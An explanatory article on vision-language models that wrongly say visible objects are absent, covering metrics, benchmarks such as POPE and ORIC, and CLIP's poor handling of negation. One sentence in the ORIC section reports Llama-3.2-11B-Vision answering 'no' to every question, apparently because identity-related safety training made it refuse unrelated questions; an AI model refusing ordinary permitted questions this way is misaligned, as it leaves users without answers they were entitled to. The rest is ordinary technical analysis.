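# When vision-language models deny what an image shows

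## What does it mean for a model to deny what an image shows?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes an image and text as input and either writes a reply or scores how well the two match. People use VLMs to caption photographs, read charts and inspect medical scans. Sometimes a VLM says that something is absent from an image when it is clearly visible. *Two Causes, Not One* (Si, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a person in the image is holding a spoon, but the model answers "no" when asked "Is there a spoon in the image?"

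A model makes a false denial when it says that something visible in an image is absent. This is a different mistake from inventing an object, and accuracy, the most common score for VLMs, can hide it completely.

### From pixels to "no"

Most VLMs that write text have three parts, the first of which is the vision encoder. It cuts the image into small square patches, for example 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers. It then updates each vector using the others, so that the vector carries information about the patch's surroundings as well as the patch itself, as Vo explains in *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a textbook on these models.

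A small connecting network then converts the vectors into image tokens, which have the same format as the words and pieces of words that a language model processes. In the Qwen3-VL models, this network merges each two-by-two block of vectors into one token, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). With 16-pixel patches, a photograph of 640 by 640 pixels would give 1,600 vectors and 400 image tokens. Each token would cover a square 32 pixels wide, so a small spoon might fill two or three tokens.

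The last part is a language model, the kind of system behind text chatbots. It receives the image tokens in the same context as the question and handles them like any other token, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains for the older Qwen2.5-VL. It then writes its reply one token at a time. Si and colleagues write the probability of each token as p(yₜ | v, x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), where v is the image, x is the question and the y's are the tokens of the reply. The formula includes the image at every step, so the image is as available for the twentieth word as for the first. It also includes the reply so far, so if a reply starts with "No", every later word depends on that "No" as well as on the image and the question.

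A yes/no answer is decided in one such step. Suppose the model gives "No" a probability of 51% and "Yes" 49%, and the software always picks the more likely token. The user sees "No", just as they would if its probability were 99%.

The language model has usually learned from a great deal of text before it receives any images, so it already expects kitchens to have sinks and bicycles to have two wheels. The language prior is what a model expects to be true, based on text and typical scenes, before it takes the image into account.

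Some VLMs only score how well a picture matches a caption and don't generate text. They turn the picture and the caption into one vector each and return a number for how close the two vectors are, which makes them useful for image search.

### Four errors that are easy to confuse

The spoon case is the simplest form of false denial, because the question names the object and the model wrongly answers that it isn't there. A model can also deny something it wasn't asked about, as when it ends a caption with "no people are visible" although the image shows a man at the window.

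Silent omission is failing to mention something without claiming it is absent. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) pasted a yellow star onto chest images and asked four models to count the pairs of ribs. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, counted ribs and left out the star every time. When Shin asked it to describe everything in the same images, it reported the star in nearly all of them. One could object that the model did what it was told when it only counted ribs. Shin replies that people who miss a gorilla while counting basketball passes are also doing what they were told, and that a missed finding on a scan does harm either way. The objection gives some reason not to call silence an error, but it doesn't apply to the spoon answer, because the user asked about the spoon.

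Fabrication is the opposite error, in which the model describes something that is not in the image. Si and colleagues show a picture with a toilet but no sink. When asked about a sink, the model answers that there is one, presumably because toilets and sinks often appear together in its training images.

A model that misreads negation makes a mistake about the sentence, and it may have encoded the image correctly. For example, a photo library search for "a kitchen with no people" might return kitchens full of people. This tendency to treat "no X" as "X" is called affirmation bias. Negative wording also causes problems in tests of false denial. If the question is "Is there no spoon in the image?", the answer "no" could mean that there is a spoon or that there isn't, so a clean test asks "Is there a spoon in the image?"

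Researchers in this field use terms loosely. Si and colleagues use "omission hallucination" both for a wrong "no" and for a failure to describe an object that is there, so readers have to check what a paper's "omission rate" counts. The difference matters because a user can draw out what a model left unsaid with a broader request, but has little reason to ask again after a firm "no".

### What counts as visible

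A model's denial is false only if the object is visible in the image, and a benchmark's answer key can be wrong about that. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) rechecked the 500 photographs used in POPE, a standard set of yes/no questions about objects. Two people looked at each question and agreed on an answer. Of the key's "yes" answers, 9.3% were wrong, and another 13.8% depended on how one defines the object. For example, the key counted a scooter as a motorcycle and parsley as broccoli. A model that correctly answered "no" to the broccoli question would be marked wrong.

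Errors in the other direction were much rarer (1.7% of the "no" answers in the key), so the faulty key mainly inflates the count of denials. InternVL2.5-78B, a model with downloadable weights, answered "no" for 16.9% of the objects that the original key listed as present. That fell to 6.6% after Neuhaus and Hein fixed the wrong labels and dropped the doubtful ones.

A stronger check is to ask people the same question as the model. Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *MissingBench-Verified* with 452 photographs of ordinary objects, asking whether a named part, such as a kettle's spout, was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. Three annotators saw the photographs mixed with edited copies in which the part had been removed, and nobody told them which were which. None of their 1,356 answers on the unedited photographs was "not visible". Nine VLMs released in 2026 gave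 that answer for between 0.2% and 5.8% of the same photographs. The perfect human score partly reflects selection, since Luo and colleagues had picked photographs in which the part was in plain view. But that selection also makes it hard to attribute a model's "not visible" to the picture. The middle option helps too, because it gives the model an alternative to "not visible" when a part is merely small or blurred.

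We can also ask the same model again in a different way. Shin counts an omission only if the model reports the object in the same image under an open request, and measures the effect as the reporting rate under the open request minus the rate under the narrow one. A report under the open request shows that the model could have reported the object, which no human annotator can show. But the model's second answer can also be wrong. When Shin asked GPT-4o to describe everything, including anything unexpected, it reported an artificial object 36% of the time on images with no added object. Some of its reports of the star may therefore have been lucky guesses, although across the whole test it reported an object far more often when there was one.

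The two checks can disagree. People may immediately see a detail that a model never reports, however the question is worded, perhaps because the encoder loses it. If the model answers "no", that is still a false denial, but rewording the question is unlikely to fix it.

### Counting denials

When people have checked the answers to a set of yes/no questions about objects, each of a model's replies falls into one of four cells. The letters stand for the number of replies in each cell.

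| | Model answers "yes" | Model answers "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Object is present | correct report (a) | false denial (b) |
| Object is absent | fabrication (c) | correct "no" (d) |

Presence recall is the share of questions about present objects that get a "yes": a / (a + b). If every reply is a yes or a no, the false-denial rate is one minus presence recall, or b / (a + b). The yes-rate is the share of all questions that get a "yes": (a + c) / (a + b + c + d). Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly: (a + d) / (a + b + c + d).

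Accuracy is not enough. In an invented example, two models each answer 200 questions, 100 about objects that are present and 100 about objects that are absent.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to present objects | 60 | 80 |
| "No" to present objects | 40 | 20 |
| "Yes" to absent objects | 2 | 22 |
| "No" to absent objects | 98 | 78 |
| Accuracy | 158 of 200 = 79% | 158 of 200 = 79% |
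| Presence recall | 60% | 80% |
| False-denial rate | 40% | 20% |
| Yes-rate | 62 of 200 = 31% | 102 of 200 = 51% |

A and B would tie on a leaderboard sorted by accuracy because A denies twice as many visible objects as B but almost never invents one. Which is better depends on the job. B is riskier for checking whether the guard has come off a saw, since it might report a guard that isn't there, while A is riskier for screening X-rays, since it might deny a visible shadow on the lung.

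The yes-rate shows the difference. When a test has equal numbers of present and absent objects, accuracy plus yes-rate equals presence recall plus one half, so the false-denial rate is 1.5 minus accuracy minus yes-rate. For model A that is 1.5 − 0.79 − 0.31 = 0.40. This formula is useful for older papers that report accuracy and yes-rate but not false denials. It fails if the test is unbalanced or if some replies are neither yes nor no.

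Real models can have nearly the same accuracy but different rates of false denial. On the original POPE labels, Neuhaus and Hein measured an accuracy of 89.5% for InternVL2.5-26B and 89.4% for the larger 78B model. The smaller model answered yes to 54.0% of the questions and the larger one to 43.7%. The smaller model denied 6.5% of the objects labelled present, while the larger one denied 16.9% but fabricated far less. With corrected labels, the false-denial rates fall to 1.0% and 6.6%, so the larger model still denies more.

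Accuracy becomes less informative when most of the objects in the test questions are absent from the images. With 5 present objects and 95 absent ones, a program that answers "no" to every question scores 95% while denying all 5 present objects.

Presence recall has the opposite weakness, since a model can score well by answering "yes" to almost everything. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), who introduced POPE in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, found that three early models answered "yes" to between 95% and 100% of all questions. One of them, LLaVA, had a presence recall of 99.8% but an accuracy of 54.4% on the easiest version of the test, barely better than chance. A low false-denial rate is therefore a good sign only if the model's yes-rate is also reasonable.

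### Why fabrication came first

Those early models help explain why researchers worried about invented objects, but the worry predates them. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced CHAIR, a metric that measures what share of the objects mentioned in a model's captions are invented. They knew that captions also miss things, but reasonably set this aside for captions. A caption is a summary that nobody expects to list everything, and earlier studies had found that human judges care more about correctness than about detail.

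CHAIR leaves missed objects out of its score, since they enter neither the numerator nor the denominator. It finds objects by matching words against a list, so by its published rules "no people are visible" would count as a mention of people. If the photograph does show people, the false denial would be scored as a correct mention. *Not Every Mention Is a Claim* (2026) uses the same phrase as an example of a mention that does not assert that the object exists.

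*Mirage Probes* (2026) still describes research on VLM hallucination as primarily about content that is not in the image.

### "No" and "I cannot tell"

The four cells do not cover a model that declines to answer. If the spoon were behind a cereal box, "I cannot tell" would be the right reply, because the image does not hold enough evidence. Unlike "no", that reply is a claim about the picture rather than the scene. With the spoon in plain view, both replies are failures, but "I cannot tell" at least gives the user a reason to look again.

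Denials and "I cannot tell" answers should be counted separately. Suppose a model is asked about 100 objects that are present and answers "yes" to 60, "no" to 25 and "I cannot tell" to 15. Its presence recall is 60% and its false-denial rate is 25%. One minus presence recall would overstate the false-denial rate as 40%, because it includes the 15 "I cannot tell" answers.

VLMs rarely decline to answer unprompted. In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) asked models questions that the photograph could not settle. Eight open models declined 11.4% of the time on average, and three closed ones 16.3%. When asked directly whether the question was answerable, the open models recognised 78.0% of the unanswerable ones and the closed models 94.9%. If models are equally reluctant to decline questions about whether an object is there, some false denials come from models that were uncertain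 but answered "no".

Under the direct prompt, however, the closed models also judged nearly a third of the answerable questions to be unanswerable, even though the evidence was in the picture. A test that offers "cannot tell" as an option may well turn some denials into abstentions, in which case its false-denial rate is not comparable with that of a test that allows only yes and no.

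## How often do models miss objects that are plainly visible?

How often models miss a visible object depends mostly on whether it fits the scene. Most VLMs wrongly deny fewer than one in ten everyday objects in their usual surroundings. But *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, denied 29% of the visible objects in a test built around things that look out of place, such as a train in an office. Both figures come from yes/no questions about photographs, and they depend heavily on how researchers choose the questions.

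### How POPE works

POPE, a benchmark from 2023, uses 500 photographs from COCO, a public collection in which people labelled 80 kinds of object. Each photograph has six questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?" Three are about objects listed in the photograph's COCO labels, and three are about objects that aren't. Half of the expected answers are "yes", so a program that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

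Li, Du and colleagues chose the absent objects in three ways, which give three versions of the test:

- The random version uses any of the 80 kinds of object that are not in the photograph.
- The popular version uses the missing objects that are most common in the whole collection.
- The adversarial version uses the missing objects that most often appear alongside the ones in the photograph. If there is a laptop and a keyboard but no mouse, the question is likely to be about a mouse.

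The popular and adversarial versions are harder because models tend to invent common objects and objects that usually appear with those in the picture. They don't make false denials more likely, because all three versions use the same 1,500 questions about present objects. When Neuhaus and Hein tested InternVL2.5-26B, its accuracy fell from 94.7% on the random version to 84.7% on the adversarial one. The model denied 98 of the listed objects in both versions, so the entire drop came from inventing objects.

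Not every early model answered "yes" to almost everything. On the random version, MiniGPT-4 denied 17% of the objects listed as present and InstructBLIP denied 6%. Li, Du and colleagues also checked whether the models' answers matched their own captions. InstructBLIP answered "no" for 1,303 objects and mentioned none of them in its captions, while MiniGPT-4 answered "no" for 1,445 and mentioned five. This is good evidence that the models were consistent, but it reveals little about how often they denied visible objects. Most of the "no" answers were correct, and InstructBLIP's captions mentioned only 664 objects altogether, so they would have left out many visible objects anyway.

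### Why a high POPE score came to mean little

Because 9.3% of the objects that POPE lists as present are not in the photographs, someone who answered every question correctly would have a presence recall of only about 91%. InternVL2.5-26B-MPO, a variant of the model above, scored 95.9%. It answered "no" to only 61 of the 1,500 questions about listed objects, although roughly 140 of those objects were absent, so it must have wrongly answered "yes" about nearly 80 of them.

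These errors also distort rankings. POPE's main score is F1, which combines presence recall with precision, the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

InternVL2.5-26B ranked first of 17 models by F1 on the original labels but tenth on the corrected ones. The larger 78B model, which denies more objects and reports fewer that aren't there, rose from twelfth to second.

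With the corrected labels, Neuhaus and Hein found false-denial rates between 0.2% and 13.3%, with 15 of the 17 models below 10%. These are probably the best available estimates for everyday objects and models of that generation. Rates this low make it hard to tell good models apart. The model with the 0.2% rate had the worst F1 score because it so often reported objects that weren't there.

Models may also need little of the image to do well on POPE. Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, deleted image tokens at random before the language model received them. With 75% of the tokens deleted, the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B fell by only about 3%. Two larger models, Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma-3-12B, showed no steady decline, and both did slightly better with a quarter of the tokens deleted than with none deleted.

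The models do use the image. Without one, six of the seven models that Lan and colleagues tested scored 50% or 51%, which is what guessing would give. The tokens that remain after deletion may also carry traces of the deleted ones, because the vision encoder has already mixed information between patches. To avoid this problem, Lan and colleagues blacked out 75% of the photograph, and accuracy fell from between 94% and 98% to between 76% and 81%. A model that drops from 97% to 78% has lost about 40% of its advantage over guessing, though they consider the loss small for such heavy damage. Blacking out the photograph lowered accuracy far more than deleting tokens did, which suggests that many tokens repeat the same information.

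In another experiment, more directly relevant to false denials, Lan and colleagues asked models about objects that were present in photographs, then blacked out only the object's own pixels. The models answered "yes" to between 93% and 99% of the questions with the photographs intact, and to between 67% and 94% with the object blacked out. Because the remaining outline can reveal the object, the researchers also covered the whole area with a black rectangle. The models still answered "yes" between 44% and 84% of the time.

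The surroundings alone were often enough for a model to answer "yes". High recall on POPE for objects that are present therefore partly reflects how well those objects fit their scenes, since a model can confirm a baseball glove at a baseball game without much evidence of the glove. Relying on the scene in this way would make a model more likely to answer "no" about an object that doesn't belong there, even if it is visible.

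### Testing objects that don't fit the scene

ORIC also uses COCO photographs, but it looks for present objects that are unexpected. The selection has four steps:

1. Rank the labelled objects in a photograph by the area they cover.
2. Treat the larger half as the scene and the smaller half as candidates.
3. Give GPT-5 the names of the scene objects, without the photograph, and ask whether each candidate is there too.
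4. Keep the candidates to which GPT-5 answers "no", and pick from them at random.

For absent objects, the aim is instead to find things that would fit the scene. Li, Ling and colleagues used CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text, to find the photograph in the collection most similar to the original. They then scored the names of objects missing from the original against that photograph and asked about the best matches. For example, they might ask about an oven when the original shows a kitchen without one.

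An initial test used 50 POPE questions, half about present objects and half about absent ones. It kept the photographs and changed only the object in each question, so a question about a baseball bat on a baseball field became one about a vehicle. Four models had macro F1 scores (the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no") between 96 and 100 on the original questions and between 58 and 61 on the new ones.

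The best of the four models fell from a macro F1 of 100 to 60.79. The paper's first version attributes these scores to GPT-4o and the current version attributes them to GPT-5, so it is unclear which model produced them. Macro F1 combines false denials and fabrications in one score, so the pilot doesn't show how many visible objects the models denied.

The full benchmark has 1,000 questions about present objects and 1,000 about absent ones. Li, Ling and colleagues averaged each model's results over four wordings of the question.

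| Model | Presence recall | False-denial rate | Fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro-7B | 81.65% | 18.35% | 31.20% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74.55% | 25.45% | 15.32% |
| InternVL3-9B | 71.55% | 28.45% | 17.65% |
| GPT-5 | 70.88% | 29.12% | 13.36% |
| VILA1.5-13B | 41.35% | 58.65% | 16.55% |
| GLM-4v-9B | 38.25% | 61.75% | 8.40% |

The fabrication rate here is the share of questions about absent objects that got a "yes". GPT-5's rate is calculated from its yes-rate and presence recall because the printed figure for correct "no" answers doesn't match the paper's other results.

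Most of these models deny visible objects more often than they invent absent ones, and GPT-5 denies visible objects about twice as often as it invents absent ones. Janus-Pro-7B has the best presence recall in the table, but it also answers "yes" for nearly a third of the absent objects. GPT-5 may be at a particular disadvantage because it also picked the present objects as unexpected ones, and other models might have picked different ones.

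### Could something else explain the denials?

Small objects are harder to recognise in any scene, and ORIC chooses its present objects from the smaller half of the labelled objects in each photograph. Li, Ling and colleagues therefore compared presence recall on POPE and ORIC for objects of similar size. An object counts as large if its area is at least 96 by 96 pixels.

| Model | Small, POPE → ORIC | Medium, POPE → ORIC | Large, POPE → ORIC |
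|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.2% → 67.9% | 88.5% → 71.7% | 94.3% → 84.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 80.0% → 70.0% | 89.7% → 77.7% | 96.4% → 85.2% |
| InternVL3-9B | 82.3% → 63.6% | 90.4% → 77.6% | 96.3% → 86.5% |
| Emu3-Chat | 68.2% → 38.7% | 81.0% → 56.6% | 94.2% → 72.0% |

Recall for objects that are present is lower on ORIC than on POPE in every comparison at a given object size, so size can't explain the whole gap. Li, Ling and colleagues conclude that unusual context matters more than size, but their numbers support only the weaker claim that context matters too. For Qwen3-VL-8B, recall is 10 to 12 points lower on ORIC than on POPE at a given size, while within ORIC it is about 15 points lower for small objects than for large ones. The large objects come closest to being plainly visible, and GPT-5 denied about 16% of them on ORIC, compared with 6% on POPE.

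Some objects are harder to see than others of the same size, for instance because something partly hides them. OWLv2, a system that searches an image for a named object, missed 37% of the ORIC objects that were present in the images. That figure depends on how confident OWLv2 must be before a detection counts, but it suggests that many of these objects are hard to spot even for a system that doesn't answer in words.

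Wrong labels could also make models appear to miss objects. ORIC uses the same COCO labels as POPE, and it could easily make the problem worse by selecting present objects that are unexpected in their scenes. If the labels list a motorcycle where one would be odd, the object may not be a motorcycle. Li, Ling and colleagues checked 150 questions about present objects and 150 about absent ones by hand. They checked whether the labels were right, and whether the present objects were unexpected and the absent ones plausible, and found errors in 2%.

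That is about six questions. Even if all six were about present objects, the label error rate for those would be 4%, less than half of what Neuhaus and Hein found in POPE. Either ORIC's questions are cleaner or its checkers were more lenient about doubtful cases. Another comparison suggests that label errors aren't the main problem. On 200 questions where human annotators' answers replaced the COCO labels, Qwen3-VL-8B had a presence recall of 76.5%, close to its 74.6% on the full test. Only about 100 of those questions were about present objects, so the true figure could be several points higher or lower.

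The format of the answers can also create denials, and the wording of the question might too. One of ORIC's four wordings is "Have you noticed {object} in the image?", which a model might take as a question about itself. Li, Du and colleagues had earlier tried the same four wordings on LLaVA and reported that its F1 stayed between 66.7 and 68.7. But a program that always answers "yes" gets 66.7 on a balanced test, and LLaVA answered "yes" to almost everything, so its stable score is weak evidence about models that sometimes say "no".

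ORIC also scores every reply as a yes or a no, and GPT-5 classifies replies that contain neither word. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision was scored as "no" on every question, giving it a false-denial rate of 100% and an accuracy of 50%. Li, Ling and colleagues attribute this to safety training about people's identities that affected unrelated questions too. If they are right, the model's behaviour is closer to a refusal than to a denial, and its score doesn't measure which objects it can recognise.

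When Lan and colleagues added an "unknown" option to POPE's yes-or-no questions, the seven models chose it at most 3% of the time on undamaged photographs. Requiring a yes or no therefore hides little of these models' uncertainty about ordinary objects, though it may hide more about the harder objects in ORIC.

### More than one image

People often give a model several pictures at once, which makes objects easier to miss. In *Fine-Grained Multi-Image Object Hallucination Benchmark*, Min, Kim and colleagues tested 29 models on questions such as "Is there at least one surfboard in any of these images?" These questions used a re-annotated version of COCO, and three annotators validated every question in the benchmark. The table gives accuracy on the questions about whether objects are present.

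| | Easy questions | Present objects that are small, partly hidden or hard to recognise | Eight images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.4% | 78.4% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.0% | 80.7% | 56.4% |
| Average of all models | 62.4% | 51.5% | 30.0% |

These figures don't give false-denial rates, because many of the questions are multiple choice and a model can also get one wrong by picking an absent object or by answering "all of them" when only some of the images contain the object. The middle column is the most relevant to false denials. GPT-5 drops 13 points in that column and Gemini 2.5 Pro drops about two. Both drop far more when the number of images grows.

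Min and colleagues also compared asking about all the images together with asking about each one separately and combining the answers. Separate questions gave better accuracy in every model they compared. They could have lowered accuracy, because each extra question is another chance to invent the object as well as to find it. For someone looking for a surfboard in ten holiday photographs, it is probably worth asking about each one separately.

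### Objects missing from descriptions

Yes/no tests cover only the objects named in their questions. For free descriptions, the AMBER benchmark measures coverage, the share of an image's annotated content that the description mentions. A description with low coverage leaves objects out but doesn't deny that they are there. Lan and colleagues found that coverage fell modestly when they damaged the images and more sharply when they removed them altogether. Coverage may therefore share a weakness with POPE, because a model can get some objects right by guessing what is likely to be there.

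Lan and colleagues replaced 117 questions about whether an object was present with an open question about which objects are in the image, then checked where the original object ranked among the tokens the model could write. The median rank was 85. They take this as a sign that the model represents the object only weakly. That seems too strong, because a photograph contains many objects and a reply can name only one at a time, so the model could still name a low-ranked object later in its answer.

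### Which models these results cover

GPT-5 is the only closed model in ORIC, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are the only closed models in the multi-image test. Neither test includes a Claude model. The newest open models in either test are from the Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 families. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, so the 29% for GPT-5 does not measure their current models.

The nine VLMs from 2026 that took the MissingBench-Verified test each denied at most 5.8% of the visible object parts. The test also includes copies of the images with the part edited out, so a model can't do well by always answering "visible". These rates are much lower than those on ORIC, but the parts were in plain view and belonged to the objects they were on, like a spout on a kettle. The newer models may be better, or the questions may be easier. Running the same nine models on ORIC would help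 separate these explanations.

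## Do models understand the words "no" and "not"?

In VLMs that score how well a caption fits an image, the word "no" has little effect on the score. These models can therefore pick a caption that says an object is absent because the object is in the image. VLMs that write answers handle negation much better, but the open models researchers tested in 2026 still got more than a quarter of negated questions wrong.

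Misreading "no" can cause a false denial only when the text contains a negative word. Questions in POPE and ORIC, such as "Is there a train in the image?", don't contain one, so the denials described so far must have some other cause. Negation matters when a caption or answer option says that something is absent, or when the user's question is negative.

### How a caption that denies a dog can win

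CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the best-known model that scores captions. Its image encoder and text encoder produce vectors of length one in the same shared embedding space, so the software can compare an image with a caption directly. The score is their cosine similarity, which for vectors of length one is the sum of the products of their entries:

similarity(u, v) = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ

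The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. CLIP trains on tens of thousands of images and their captions at a time. Training raises the similarity between each image and its own caption and lowers its similarity to the other captions.

In an invented example, a photo shows a dog on a sofa, and the software must choose between the captions "no dog" and "a sofa". CLIP gives "no dog" a similarity of 0.29 and "a sofa" 0.24, so the software picks "no dog". The word "dog" moves the caption's vector towards photos of dogs, and the word "no" hardly moves it back. If the sofa were empty, "no dog" might score only 0.17 and the software would correctly pick "a sofa", so it would pick "no dog" only when a dog is present.

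Affirmation bias can produce a false denial. In *Negation Through Affirmation*, Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar (2026) show a case in which CLIP chose "No tennis racket is present in this image" when the right answer was that the image did not include a car.

### What NegBench found

In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) measured the problem using NegBench, a benchmark of 79,239 examples in 18 task variations. It uses photographs from COCO and VOC2007, video clips, chest X-rays and pairs of generated images that differ by one object. For each image, they listed objects that were present and others that were plausible but absent. They wrote captions from templates, and a language model reworded the captions for most of the tasks.

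In the retrieval task, the model has to find the image in a collection that matches a caption such as "a beach with no people". The usual measure is recall@5, the share of captions for which the intended image is among the top five results. On COCO, CLIP's recall@5 fell from 54.8% with ordinary captions to 48.0% with negated ones. The drops were larger on the generated pairs, reaching 23 points for NegCLIP, a version of CLIP with extra training on word order and sentence structure.

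In the multiple-choice task, the model picks the right caption from four. The correct answer may affirm something, negate something or do both. One VOC2007 image contains a motorbike and no person. In brief, its four captions report:

- no person (correct)
- a person but no motorbike
- a person
- no motorbike

A model that matches the word "motorbike" to the motorbike in an image and ignores the negation will choose the option that falsely says there is no motorbike. On VOC2007, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct answer was affirmative and 3% of the time when it was negative. Pokhrel and colleagues repeated the measurement and got 82.6% and 3.3%.

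Guessing among the four sentences would give 25%, so a score of 3% means that CLIP favors the wrong ones. Alhamoud and colleagues found that most models often chose sentences that negated an object in the picture. But some of CLIP's wrong picks are fabrications, such as the caption that puts a person in the motorbike photo, so the score doesn't mean that CLIP denies 97% of visible objects.

The word "not" has some effect on CLIP, but usually too little to outweigh the word that follows it. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Know "No" Better*, gave CLIP photographs of faces and pairs of captions such as "a person wearing glasses" and "a person not wearing glasses". Its average accuracy across 40 attributes was 60.8%, where guessing gives 50%.

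Alhamoud and colleagues compared versions of CLIP with 86 million, 307 million and 632 million parameters and found that the larger ones were no better at understanding negation. SigLIP and AIMV2, two newer models of the same kind, didn't beat the original CLIP either.

### Captions rarely mention what is missing

People who caption a photograph describe what is in it. Park and colleagues searched the 414 million captions of LAION-400M, a public collection used to train open versions of CLIP, and found negation words in 2.91 million of them, or 0.70%. The 0.7% figure in later papers comes from this search. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026) cites an earlier count in which over 28% of sentences in English books and 27% of those in conversations contained negation.

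A model can learn even less about negation than that 0.7% suggests, because the negation often has nothing to do with the picture. Park and colleagues give the example of a photo of ribs whose caption includes "You will NOT fail with this technique".

The training method makes the shortage worse. CLIP has to rank the caption for a photo of a dog on grass above thousands of others, nearly all about other things. Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026), in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, point out that a batch rarely contains both "a dog on the grass" and "a dog not on the grass". A model that treats captions as unordered bags of words can therefore do well in training without learning what "not" does.

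If rarity is the main cause, adding negated captions to the training data should help. Alhamoud and colleagues tested this on a collection of about 10 million captioned images. They used a language model to list objects that might be in each image but weren't in its caption, and an object detector to check that they were absent. They then used the language model to generate about 30 million captions mentioning the absences. A second set of about 40 million captions gave each image one correct description and three wrong ones. The table shows the results for CLIP on COCO.

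| Extra training | Recall@5, ordinary captions | Recall@5, negated captions | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 48.0% | 39.2% |
| Same images, original captions | 58.8% | 54.5% | 34.7% |
| Negated captions | 58.5% | 57.8% | 47.3% |
| Negated captions and multiple-choice sets | 54.2% | 51.9% | 54.4% |

Recall on negated captions rises by about 10 points from the first row to the third. But training on the same images with their original captions already adds 6.5 points, so the negation itself adds about three. The multiple-choice gain is better evidence that negated captions help, because training on the original captions lowered that score. NegCLIP's multiple-choice accuracy rose even more, from 28.6% to 56.2%. Some of this may come from practice with the format, since the second set of captions has the same form as the test.

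Park and colleagues improved CLIP with far less data, retraining only its text encoder on 229,000 image-caption pairs. On a test that pairs a caption saying an object is present with one saying it is absent, accuracy for the smallest version of CLIP rose from 71.0% to 80.2%. On a harder test that includes negated actions and attributes, it rose from 57.7% to 64.1%. Most of the new captions relied on a VLM, LLaVA-1.6, to confirm that an object was absent. If LLaVA-1.6 wrongly denied a visible object, the new caption would train CLIP to make the same mistake.

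Training on more negated captions doesn't always help. According to *From No to Know* (2025), a survey of the field, models can learn superficial cues from them. For example, Alhamoud and colleagues found that ConCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on template-based negations, gives nearly the same vector to every negated caption, so it barely distinguishes "no dog" from "no car".

Sammani and colleagues also question how researchers score retrieval. COCO has several suitable photographs for a caption about a clean kitchen with no people, but the scoring counts only one as correct. They had Qwen3-VL models check whether each retrieved image fitted the caption and whether the excluded object was absent. With the 32-billion-parameter judge, CLIP's top result passed both checks 40.3% of the time, and the version that Alhamoud and colleagues had trained passed 43.8% of the time. However, a judge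 that falsely denies that the excluded object is present will pass a bad result. The smaller Qwen3-VL-8B, which Sammani and colleagues also used as a judge, denied a quarter of the visible objects in ORIC.

### Does the geometry rule out negation?

Some researchers think that no amount of data can fix the problem, because a single vector per caption cannot represent negation. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, set out three requirements for an ideal space:

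1. "No dog" must be less similar to "dog" than to any other text.
2. A photo of a dog must be less similar to "no dog" than to any other text.
3. "No dog" and "no cat" must be more similar to each other than "dog" and "cat" are, because most scenes contain neither animal.

They show that, in a space that also represents ordinary descriptions correctly, the first two requirements force the vector for "no dog" to be the exact opposite of the vector for "dog". Reversing two vectors doesn't change their similarity, since (−d) · (−c) = d · c. "No dog" and "no cat" would therefore be exactly as similar as "dog" and "cat", which violates the third requirement.

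The proof rules out a perfect space, but an image search can work without one. For the query "no dog", it only has to rank photos without dogs above photos with them, even if a photo of a dog is more similar to "no dog" than to "submarine". The third requirement doesn't affect that ranking, because it compares captions with each other.

*SpaceVLM* (Kazemi Ranjbar, Alhamoud and Ghassemi, 2025) makes the stronger claim that no single vector can score every image without a cat above every image with one by a fixed margin. The vectors of m unrelated images without cats are nearly at right angles to one another, so their sum has a length of only about √m. Their average similarity to any caption vector is therefore at most about 1/√m. This limit approaches zero as m grows, so the cat-free images cannot all score above any fixed positive number.

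The contradiction that Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues describe arises only if the score dividing the two groups must be zero or higher. A vector pointing away from "cat" could separate them by giving images of cats negative scores and unrelated images scores near zero. The researchers' own remedy also represents a query like "a dog but not on grass" as a single vector, aimed at a region close to "dog" and far from "grass". Without retraining CLIP, it raised the model's recall@5 on COCO's negated captions from 47.9% to 55.1%, about the same as its recall on ordinary captions.

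A third argument concerns what training tends to produce. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Know-Thy-Not*, consider two images that differ only in that one has a cat and the other has a cat and a dog. The query is "a cat without a dog". In their simplified model, the difference between the two scores is:

score(cat only) − score(cat and dog) = −α × β

Here α is how strongly the second image shows the dog, and is always positive. β is how far the query's vector points towards "dog". The correct image scores higher only if β is negative. Training pulls the caption's vector towards those of matching images, none of which contain dogs, so this pull can bring β to zero but no lower. When β is zero, the dog doesn't affect the score and the two images tie.

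CLIP's training also pushes captions away from images that don't match, which could make β negative. Kim and colleagues argue that this push mostly teaches a general reaction to the word "without", whatever follows it. ConCLIP's nearly identical vectors for negated captions fit that account. Their argument is the most convincing of the three, but it describes a weakness of the training method, and a vector with a negative β can still exist in the space.

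### Getting negation out of existing models

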